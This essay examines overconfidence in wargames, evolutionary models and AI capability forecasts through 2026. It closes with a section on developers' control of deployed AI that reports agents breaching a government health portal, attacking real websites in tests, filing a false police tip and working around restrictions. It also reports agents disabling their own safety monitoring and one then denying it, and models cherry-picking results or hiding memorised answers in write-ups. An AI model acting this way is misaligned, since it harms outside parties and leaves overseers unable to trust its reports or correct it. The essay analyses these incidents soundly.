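In 2006 the political scientist Dominic Johnson and his colleagues published an experiment in which people played the leaders of rival countries in a crisis and could attack. Before playing, each person predicted where they would rank among 200 players. If nobody was overconfident, the predictions should have averaged about 100.

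Players who later launched unprovoked attacks had predicted, on average, that they would rank 60th, while those who avoided war had predicted 75th. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often. The players who expected to do best tended to do worst, so their confidence does not seem to have come from ability.

The predictions are good evidence of overplacement because players made them before they knew how the game would go. They are weaker evidence that overconfidence leads to war. Johnson and his colleagues did not manipulate the players' confidence, so something else could explain both the predictions and the attacks. A player who already planned to attack might have predicted a high rank because she thought attacking was a good strategy. The difference in predicted rank between attackers and peaceful players was also modest, since even the peaceful players expected to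 finish well above the middle. Heads of government also decide under different conditions from the players, with advisers, weeks to decide and far more to fear from defeat.

### When overconfidence pays

*The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2011) presents a model in which overconfidence can survive because it is advantageous. This offers a possible explanation for why neither evolution nor experience has eliminated overconfidence, even if it makes people lose.

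Two individuals want something worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it for nothing. If both do, they fight, each pays a cost c, and the stronger one wins the prize. Each claims the prize if it believes it is stronger, but sees the other's strength with some error. An overconfident individual also adds a fixed amount to its estimate of its own strength. (Subtracting the same amount from its estimate of the rival would have exactly the same effect, so in this model overrating oneself and underrating the rival are the same mistake.)

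Overconfidence can be an advantage because a stronger rival will sometimes hold back. Suppose the prize is worth 10, fighting uses up 10 whether you win or lose, the rival claims the prize half the time, and you would lose three fights out of four. If you claim the prize, half the time you gain 10 without a fight. The other half of the time you use up 10 fighting and win the prize one time in four, for an average loss of 7.5. Averaged over both cases, you gain 1.25. Someone who knew she was probably weaker, and claimed only when she thought she was stronger, would miss this gain.

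How large the prize has to be depends on what kind of errors individuals make about their rivals:

- If the errors are always the same size, a population made up entirely of overconfident individuals is the only stable outcome when r/c is above 3/2. Between 1/3 and 3/2, overconfident and underconfident individuals can exist side by side, and unbiased ones can survive if the errors are small enough. Below 1/3, a population of underconfident individuals is stable.
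- If the errors vary along a bell curve, overconfidence wins when r/c is above about 0.7 and underconfidence wins below that. Unbiased individuals do best only at the exact point in between.

In both versions, larger errors favour a larger bias, but individuals who always claim the prize do worse than those who are somewhat overconfident. *Fortune Favours the Bold*, a computer simulation of states at war, also found advantages to overconfidence.

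The main weakness of the argument is its assumption that individuals compare strengths but ignore the size of the prize, the cost of fighting and the chance that the rival will back down. In the example above, a person with accurate beliefs who considered these factors would also claim the prize. Johnson and Fowler more or less accept this. They show that overconfident individuals behave as if they had calculated the risk, and suggest that evolution favoured the bias because it is a simpler way to reach the same decision. That is plausible for animals and perhaps for early humans, but it is a poor reason for a government to be overconfident, since a government can do the calculation.

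It is also hard to test whether human overconfidence evolved in this way, because the model can produce overconfidence or underconfidence depending on r/c, and nobody knows what r/c was for our ancestors. Johnson and Fowler take it as established that people are generally overconfident, but Moore and Healy's students underplaced themselves whenever a quiz was hard.

Even if the model is right about the past, overconfidence may not be beneficial now. Johnson and Fowler suspect that overconfidence does harm in many modern settings, including war, where the losses from fighting (c) have grown relative to what one can win (r). In a nuclear war, c would be so large that r/c would be close to zero, and underconfidence would be the better strategy.

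### Judging an unfamiliar agent

The players in these experiments competed against other people, often fellow students, and had a fair idea of what such people can do. Applying the results to an agent unlike any the players had met requires some extrapolation.

Moore and Healy's model gives the clearest prediction: the less people know about an agent, the closer their estimate of it will stay to what they first expected. Suppose a judge expects an agent to score 5 and, knowing little about it, gives the evidence a weight of only 0.2. She will guess 5.8 if the evidence points to 9, and 4.2 if it points to 1. She will therefore underestimate an agent that is better than she expected and overestimate one that is worse.

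A more serious problem is that people judge how hard a task is for others by how hard they find it themselves. This works fairly well when everyone finds the same things hard, but it can mislead them badly when the agent is very different. With the weights from the earlier example, someone who scores 1 on a task will guess 3 for the agent, even if the agent finds the task easy and would score 9. Someone who scores 9 will guess 7 for an agent that would score 1. So we should expect people to underestimate an unfamiliar agent at tasks that are hard for them and easy for it, and to overestimate it when the reverse is true. Fighting in the Gurkhas' own mountains, for example, was easier for the Gurkhas than for their opponents.

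The cognitive hierarchy model predicts that people will underestimate an agent that plans at least as far ahead as they do and overestimate one that doesn't plan at all. For example, a two-step player facing someone who chooses at random will think her opponent has probably thought about the game. But people sometimes assume that a rival reasons as they do, as in the mirror-imaging behind the missile gap.

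Johnson and Fowler expect people to be most biased about new and untested enemies, because those are the rivals they know least about. They predict that people will underrate such a rival when the prize is worth much more than the losses from fighting for it, and overrate the rival when those losses would be too great.

These predictions conflict when people compete with an unfamiliar rival for a large prize at a task that proves harder than they expected. Johnson and Fowler would expect people to underrate the rival, but by Moore and Healy's reasoning they should overrate the rival if the task is equally hard for both. The wargame players overrated themselves, as Johnson and Fowler would expect, but they made their predictions before they learned how hard the game was. Moore and Healy's prediction has better support because they measured errors in both directions, and the results matched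 their model.

People can also underestimate a rival because of who chooses to compete with it. If a hundred people judge a new competitor and their estimates are right on average, some will still rate it too low, and they are more likely to choose to compete with it.

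## Forecasts of what AI would be able to do, 1957 to 2026

The players in those games competed with other people, whose abilities they roughly knew. People who forecast AI have to judge a much less familiar kind of agent. For several decades the best-known forecasts of AI's abilities were too high, but since about 2016 the best-documented ones have more often been too low.

### Chess champions and driverless cars

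In November 1957 Herbert Simon, an American pioneer of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would become world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. He had some reason for confidence, because he and Allen Newell had recently helped write a program that proved dozens of theorems from a famous treatise on logic.

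IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996. In 1965 Simon went further and predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do, but in 1985 no machine could reliably clear a table.

Promises of self-driving cars failed in much the same way. Sergey Brin, a founder of Google, suggested in 2012 that ordinary people would have them within five years. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road the next year. Driverless cars provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in the last quarter of 2024, according to an estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A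 Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Musk was selling cars, so his promises, like the NASA managers' figure of one in 100,000, may reflect salesmanship more than belief.

Dan Mayland, the forecaster in that interview, thinks experts still expect too much of driverless cars. The median expert in a 2025 survey predicted that driverless cars would make 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. Mayland predicted 2.2%, assuming the share would double each year. He compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies still have to build the cars and satisfy regulators in one city after another.

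Failed forecasts like Simon's are also easier to remember than cautious ones from the same years. They show that confident experts can be wrong by decades, but not how often this happens.

### Lee Sedol's forecast

In March 2016 Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, played five games in Seoul against AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind. Many researchers had thought a program that strong was at least a decade away. A few weeks before the match, Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1.

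Lee had based his forecast on five games from October 2015, in which AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion. He expected the program to have improved since then, but not enough to beat him. DeepMind later rated the version that beat Fan at 3,144 on the Elo scale and the version that beat Lee at 3,739. Under the Elo formula, that 595-point gap means the older version would win about 3% of its games against the newer one. Lee may therefore have judged the October games quite well. But he was wrong to expect AlphaGo to improve at a human pace, since no professional improves that much in five months.

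The day before the match, after DeepMind had explained how the program worked, Lee said that he might not win 5–0 after all.

### The 2022 tournament

The forecasts of Simon and Lee are single cases, but in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American research group, collected many people's forecasts on 172 questions in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, and 89 were experts. Over four months they made forecasts and wrote arguments to persuade each other. They finished on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

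By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to four results that AI later achieved. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (school mathematics competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

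| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

A forecast of 9.7% for something that happens gets a Brier score of 0.82, where lower is better, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But the four mistakes were not independent, because better language models lay behind all four results. Anyone who underestimated those models was likely to miss every time, much as one tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima.

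The same people overestimated green technology, so they were not simply pessimists. Superforecasters expected machines to be removing 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and experts expected 600,000. The true figure was about 10,000. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. Perhaps they assumed that most technologies advance at a middling speed, which was too slow for AI and too fast for carbon capture.

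Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, so the experts' advantage on AI did not extend to the other questions. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and another that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median did not beat the trend rule either. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) reports that experts in an earlier study by the political psychologist Philip Tetlock also had trouble beating such rules when they forecast changes of leader, government policy and the economy.

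The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Their success is therefore no reason to expect AI to stop improving. A forecast of no change would have been the worst of all on the four AI results.

The organisers had also hoped to learn whose opinion about the danger of human extinction to trust. If people who predicted the near future well had agreed about the long-term risks, their agreement would have been useful evidence. But the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about those risks were all close to zero. Someone who gave 40% to Olympiad gold deserves credit for that forecast, but it isn't enough reason to trust her beliefs about the year 2100.

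### Forecasts for 2025 that were close

Another group of forecasters did much better. Around the end of 2024, 421 people answered a survey about AI in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reviewed the results with the survey's organisers.

| Test | Score when people answered | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
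| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

(A new OpenAI model, o3, raised the starting scores for software repair to 71.7% and for mathematics to 24% while people were still answering.)

The median forecast was almost exactly right on two tests, too high on one and too low on the other two. People were worse at forecasting AI's effects outside the laboratory. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure for the combined annual revenue of three leading AI companies, and they expected it to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

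Some participants also gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Across seven questions, 702 of the 906 ranges (77%) did. These participants were far better calibrated than the security officials Friedman studied. They did worst on revenue, where only 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

These forecasters were unusual in that most had worked on AI or studied it, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They were also forecasting only a year ahead, with recent scores to start from and a steep trend to extend. People can forecast AI quite well under these conditions. The forecasters who expected the most from AI in the long run were no more accurate than the rest.

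### A test that the models failed

Companies' claims about AI research can encourage people to expect too much. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of building an automated research intern by September 2026. It announced that month that it had succeeded, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI defines this intern as a system that can do clearly specified research jobs for a human supervisor, including some that would take an experienced researcher days.

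A month later, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) reported a harder test at Epoch AI. They asked two leading models to invent a new way of training AI that would match a recent human invention the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. It had to come up with an idea, turn it into code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

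GPT-5.6 Sol, the better of the two, achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. Its method also slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after accounting for that. Claude Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results, so a reader who trusted their write-ups would have overestimated them. In its notes, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

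Two newer models had probably seen the human paper during training, but they still fell short of it. So the models had trouble both coming up with good ideas and carrying them out.

The test covered only one invention, and OpenAI had not claimed that its intern could do such a project alone. AI can also speed up research without running it, as the evaluation group METR concluded about Anthropic that November. But anyone who inferred from the successes in mathematics that AI could already replace AI researchers in October 2026 would have been wrong.

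### The Millennium Prize forecasts

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven famous problems. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

Between August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve one of these problems or "substantially assist" in solving one. The panel has 339 experts from universities, industry and policy organisations, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In that round, 277 experts and 58 superforecasters took part. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median expert forecasts of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. The superforecasters and a sample of the public gave similar figures.

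The experts disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave at least 50% for 2030, while another quarter gave 10% or less. People in the low group wrote down their reasons:

- One mathematician contrasted the Olympiad, where students spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, with problems that "can consume entire careers without a solution".
- Another expert wrote that AI "does not seem to be able to do this sort of creative mathematical work".
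- Several thought that language models could only match patterns and that a solution would need "entirely new architectures".
- One quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

Forecasters who gave low probabilities also pointed out that one problem had been solved in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution within five years, whoever found it, would be about 18%. But Mayland notes that the problems are much older than the prize, and guesses that they have been open for 100 years on average. For seven problems, that is one solution in 700 problem-years, which would give the remaining six about a 4% chance of yielding another in five years. The record is consistent with either estimate, and neither accounts for AI getting better at mathematics.

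The first solution came within a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes break down. About 10,000 copies of an unreleased model had found the proof within 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It was the second time anyone had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems (Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*).

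The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous of the seven, followed on 20 November. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859. It states that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These points determine how the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Two independent groups confirmed the proof the next day.

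### How the two-year rule affected the forecasts

Some of the low forecasts depended on the prize's rules. The Clay Mathematics Institute considers a solution only after it has been published in a suitable outlet, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The prize for the Poincaré conjecture came more than seven years after the solution was published.

Mayland took "solved" to mean that the institute had accepted the solution. For that to happen by the end of 2027, somebody would have had to publish the solution by the end of 2025, a few months after the survey. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Many others who gave low forecasts also cited the required two-year wait, and some thought it nearly ruled out 2030 too.

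If the organisers apply the rule strictly, the answer for 2027 will be "no" even though AI has already solved two of the problems, because neither proof can meet the two-year condition before late 2028. The experts' 10% will then count as too high. The question for 2030 is still open. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has since said that the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided whether to award the prize for Riemann (The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*).

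The rule cannot explain all of the pessimism. Anyone who applied it strictly should have given 2027 a probability close to zero, but the median expert gave it 10% and so had apparently not applied the rule strictly. Mayland did apply it and still gave 2030 twice the experts' median probability.

Other forecasts were low for reasons other than the two-year rule. After the Navier–Stokes proof, superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would fall by the end of 2026. The two-year rule would have made the chance zero, so they must have been judging how hard the mathematics was. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the expected date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still in the 2040s in July, and was 2035 shortly before the proof came. The blogger Zvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, warns that such figures lag behind opinion because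 many people do not update old predictions. But Terence Tao, widely considered the world's best mathematician, suggested 2050 only 35 days before the proof (Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*).

(An older question on Metaculus, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), asked about an AI working independently and a proof in a peer-reviewed journal. Its median was December 2035, from only 17 people. The Riemann proof would not count there, because Alpöge steered Claude towards it.)

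A few people did better. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt $200, at even odds, that someone would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026, and won. In July 2026 a writer who calls himself Myk posted a fictional timeline in which someone proved it on 21 November, one day after the actual announcement. The date was probably luck, because the same timeline had a proof overturning Gödel's famous theorem in February 2027, and when thousands of people publish guesses, somebody will be nearly right.

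An event with a 20% chance should happen one time in five, so one surprise does not prove that the experts were biased. The evidence of bias is stronger because the 2022 forecasts and the later ones on Riemann were also too low. But all of these forecasts concern the same rapid improvement in AI, and writers remember them because the results were surprising.

### Why the forecasts were too low

The most direct evidence is for slow reaction to fast trends, because the panel kept making forecasts for specific dates. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a very hard programming test to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. That model solved five of the 15 problems, and earlier models had solved three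 between them, so the leap was smaller than it sounds.

The same thing happened in the spring of 2026, when the panel forecast the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of that year. The length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months. That is close to the average rate METR had found for 2019 to early 2025, but its figures for 2024 onwards already pointed to a faster one. The experts seem to have extended the older, slower trend.

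The panel's long-run views also changed little. Over nine months, the experts' average expectation of AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. These small changes may be reasonable, since a good test score in 2026 is fairly weak evidence about society in 2040. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who took steep graphs of AI progress seriously predicted AI's technical abilities well but did much worse on politics and culture.

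People can also overreact. After the Riemann proof, bettors in one market raised the chance that somebody would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% within a week. Zvi thought they had raised it too far, but that 5% had been too low. US Air Force officers made a similar jump after the Soviet bomb of 1949.

No graph indicated that the Riemann hypothesis would soon be solved. The most relevant public evidence was a failed attempt in July 2026, when Jarred Sumner of Anthropic set an unreleased version of Claude to work on it and the model tried more than 600 approaches without success. At the start of the next session Sumner encouraged it to take a leap of faith, and it replied that this was not a problem it could fix "by believing harder" (Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me*). Anthropic called the task "an unreasonable challenge".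 The model did make progress on a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the relevant zeros lie on Riemann's line, and the model raised this to 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis itself was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier, but three months later it had been solved.

Tests like this may not draw out everything a model can do. A failure shows that one model did not succeed with one set of instructions and one budget, but outsiders can easily read it as a limit on AI. Alpöge had prepared for the problem since childhood, and he could recognise promising ideas and point Claude towards them. However, it is impossible to say how much of the ability was already there in July, because Alpöge has not revealed his instructions or how much computing he used, the model may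 have improved, and his timeline of the proof begins with a result that OpenAI announced in October. The Navier–Stokes proof is a clearer example, because no ordinary test sets 10,000 copies of a model to work on one problem for days. Tests can also make a model look more capable than it is. GPT-6 Astra got the best score on Owen and Bye's task by partly reconstructing the human method, apparently from memory, and did not mention this.

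A third explanation is that forecasters judged the problems by how hard people find them. Moore and Healy's model predicts this mistake, since people who find a task hard expect others to find it hard. AI researchers call part of this pattern Moravec's paradox. Machines can be good at things people find difficult, such as long calculations, and bad at things people find trivial, such as moving objects around. Judging difficulty by human standards would make people overestimate AI at driving, which most adults can learn, and underestimate it at Go and mathematics. Mayland had the paradox in mind when he made his Millennium forecast and tried to correct for it, which may partly explain why he gave twice the median for 2030.

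This explanation fits the cases since 2012 well, but not the earlier ones. People find chess hard, yet Simon's forecast of when a computer would master it was thirty years too early. The explanation also doesn't explain why the problems were easier for AI than experts thought. Many mathematicians had assumed that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would need new theories. Either Claude supplied them, or known methods could do more than anyone had realised. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that it was too early to say which.

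Claude made the same mistake about the Riemann hypothesis. In an answer that Zvi reproduces, it put the chance of a proof within about 40 days at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. By then AI systems were among the best forecasters in the world, and one had won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, in September (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Injured professional pride therefore can't fully explain the mistake, though Claude may have absorbed human assumptions from its training text. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* shows that even a close observer's view could quickly become outdated. Its author, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and changed his mind within a year.

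Forecasters also distrusted what AI companies said, with some reason. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent predictions about AI, had resolved five of them by September 2026, four as failures. The failures included a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so its failure rate probably exaggerates how unreliable the companies are.

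In the Millennium case, the distrust made some forecasts less accurate. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might do it within a year and a half. High forecasters on the panel treated this as strong evidence, while low forecasters mostly ignored or dismissed it. Hassabis was wrong about which company would solve it first, but OpenAI's proof came only about two months after his deadline. Mayland, who also wondered whether the statement was hype, gave it more weight than anything else in his forecast.

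Forecasters who doubt a claim should discount it rather than ignore it. A forecaster who expected only one in five such promises to come true would still have had grounds to give a solution by mid-2026 about a 20% chance, before considering any other company. The median expert gave the same chance to a solution by the end of the decade, a later deadline.

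## Developers' control of AI systems in use, 2022 to 2026

Developers can observe their AI systems in use, whereas forecasters had to judge systems that did not exist yet. This should make it easier for developers to judge how well they control a system, but only if they notice when it goes wrong, and people often miss a machine's mistakes.

### People who check machines

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much. It can cause omission errors, in which people fail to act because the system gave no warning, and commission errors, in which they follow the system's bad advice although other evidence contradicts it. Stanislav Petrov avoided a commission error in 1983 when he dismissed a false satellite warning of a missile attack.

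Many governments rely on officials to catch a computer's mistakes, as Petrov did. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require a person to oversee an algorithm and found that they rest on the assumption that people can do this. The evidence suggests that people often cannot. London police officers who checked a face-recognition system's matches accepted far more than turned out to be correct. Judges do overrule computer-generated risk scores, but often to be harsher rather than to correct a mistake.

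Green thinks these policies can also do harm. An agency may buy a questionable algorithm because a person will make the final decision, and then blame that person when the algorithm makes a mistake. He adds in Hindi's *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (2025) that overseers often have many cases to review and little time.

People sometimes catch a machine's errors. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff at an American child-abuse hotline were less likely to follow a risk score when a fault had made it wrong. The staff had other information about each family, so they could tell when a score looked odd. An overseer whose only information comes from the machine has nothing to check it against.

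### Programmers who thought they were faster

The evaluation group METR tested how well people judge an AI tool they are using. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI use.

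Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning researchers predicting 38%.

Each of these programmers did about half of their tasks without AI, which gave them a comparison that the students with the button and the green light often lacked. But each did only about 15 tasks of varying length, so a 19% difference in either direction would have been hard to notice. A well-calibrated programmer might have said that she could not tell, but the programmers' estimates stayed close to what they had expected.

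The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. Even a 2% slowdown is far from a 20% saving. The programmers were working on code they knew extremely well, where help is least useful, and they used AI tools from early 2025.

In a follow-up that began that August, METR (2026) studied ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones with newer tools. The original group took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new group took 4% less. METR thinks the true savings were probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and some people refused to take part. So the belief that AI saved time was wrong in early 2025 but probably right a year later.

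People still seem to exaggerate the gain from AI. In spring 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two measures. METR could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains.

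The trial shows that daily use of a tool does not guarantee an accurate idea of what it does, though a programmer can misjudge how much time an AI tool saves and still fully control it. The incidents of 2026 bear more directly on control, but the evidence from them is much less clear-cut.

### Tests that reached the internet

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests whether the model can break into computer systems. In some tests built by an outside partner, the instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the test systems were online. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

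Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and a research model attacked other outside systems. All of them ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April 2026. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and published its findings a week later. The instructions to Claude show that the company had expected the tests to be offline.

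Anthropic could shut the tests down within hours once it knew what was happening, but it took about three months to notice.

People cannot read enough transcripts to close that gap. At one minute each, the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic eventually searched would take one person more than 900 years. Developers therefore use automated monitors, and people read what the monitors flag. A reviewer who assumes that nothing is wrong because a monitor flagged nothing could make the same omission error as someone who trusts any other alarm.

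### A breached health portal and a false murder tip

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI apologised that month. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) calls the break-in the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website.

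In September OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected behaviour, and by mid-October it had published 19, most of them from May or June (as counted in Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). On 20 October it described two recent cases in which its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents had then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be harmless persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

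Anthropic published a similar set of cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The best documented is a false tip to the police. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police website, was about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe any suspect.

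Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Claude's instructions barred it from logging in or sharing personal information, but not from submitting forms. Anthropic interprets the transcript as Claude making up sample content, not trying to deceive anyone.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, so most of the delay was in finding the tip. The police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". The Medicare delay, from June to September, is harder to interpret because OpenAI could have found the breach late or reported it late.

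Some of Anthropic's other cases were simple misunderstandings. In one test Claude was supposed to stop before submitting a form, but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. In other cases the model knowingly worked around a restriction to finish its task, for example to get data that normally cost money. Anthropic calls this "persistence" and says it accounts for most of the behaviour in its report.

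Models' persistence in working around limits is more worrying than their misunderstandings. Better information can keep a model from misreading a form, but a more capable model may be better at working around limits.

### How much harm the incidents did

The direct harm was small. Australia's prime minister called the effects of the Medicare breach minor, although he called the incident "completely unacceptable". The police said their website flagged the false tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. But the spam filter belonged to the police, so its success is little evidence of how well Anthropic controlled its model.

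Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, divide losses of control into three degrees. A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. A bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult and costly to contain. A strict loss of control is permanent, as human extinction would be. The 2026 incidents look like deviations on this scale.

The companies also reported much of this themselves. Anthropic found the summer's incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. A company that searches hard and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither. It is less clear that disclosure was still voluntary by October. A spokesman for the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, said that immediate disclosure of incidents was "not optional".

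Both companies then tightened their controls. OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and automatically pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic built a similar system and moved about 150 product engineers to security work. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a further search of the company's test systems found several set-up mistakes but no damage to outside systems. After the October cases, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

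These measures were useful, but they came after the incidents. That October, outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents, and the company has since expanded that monitoring. Both companies also slowed or paused some training and releases, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that neither stopped altogether.

### How fast Anthropic's research was accelerating

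A developer also has to know how quickly its systems are improving, because that determines how long it has to prepare. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

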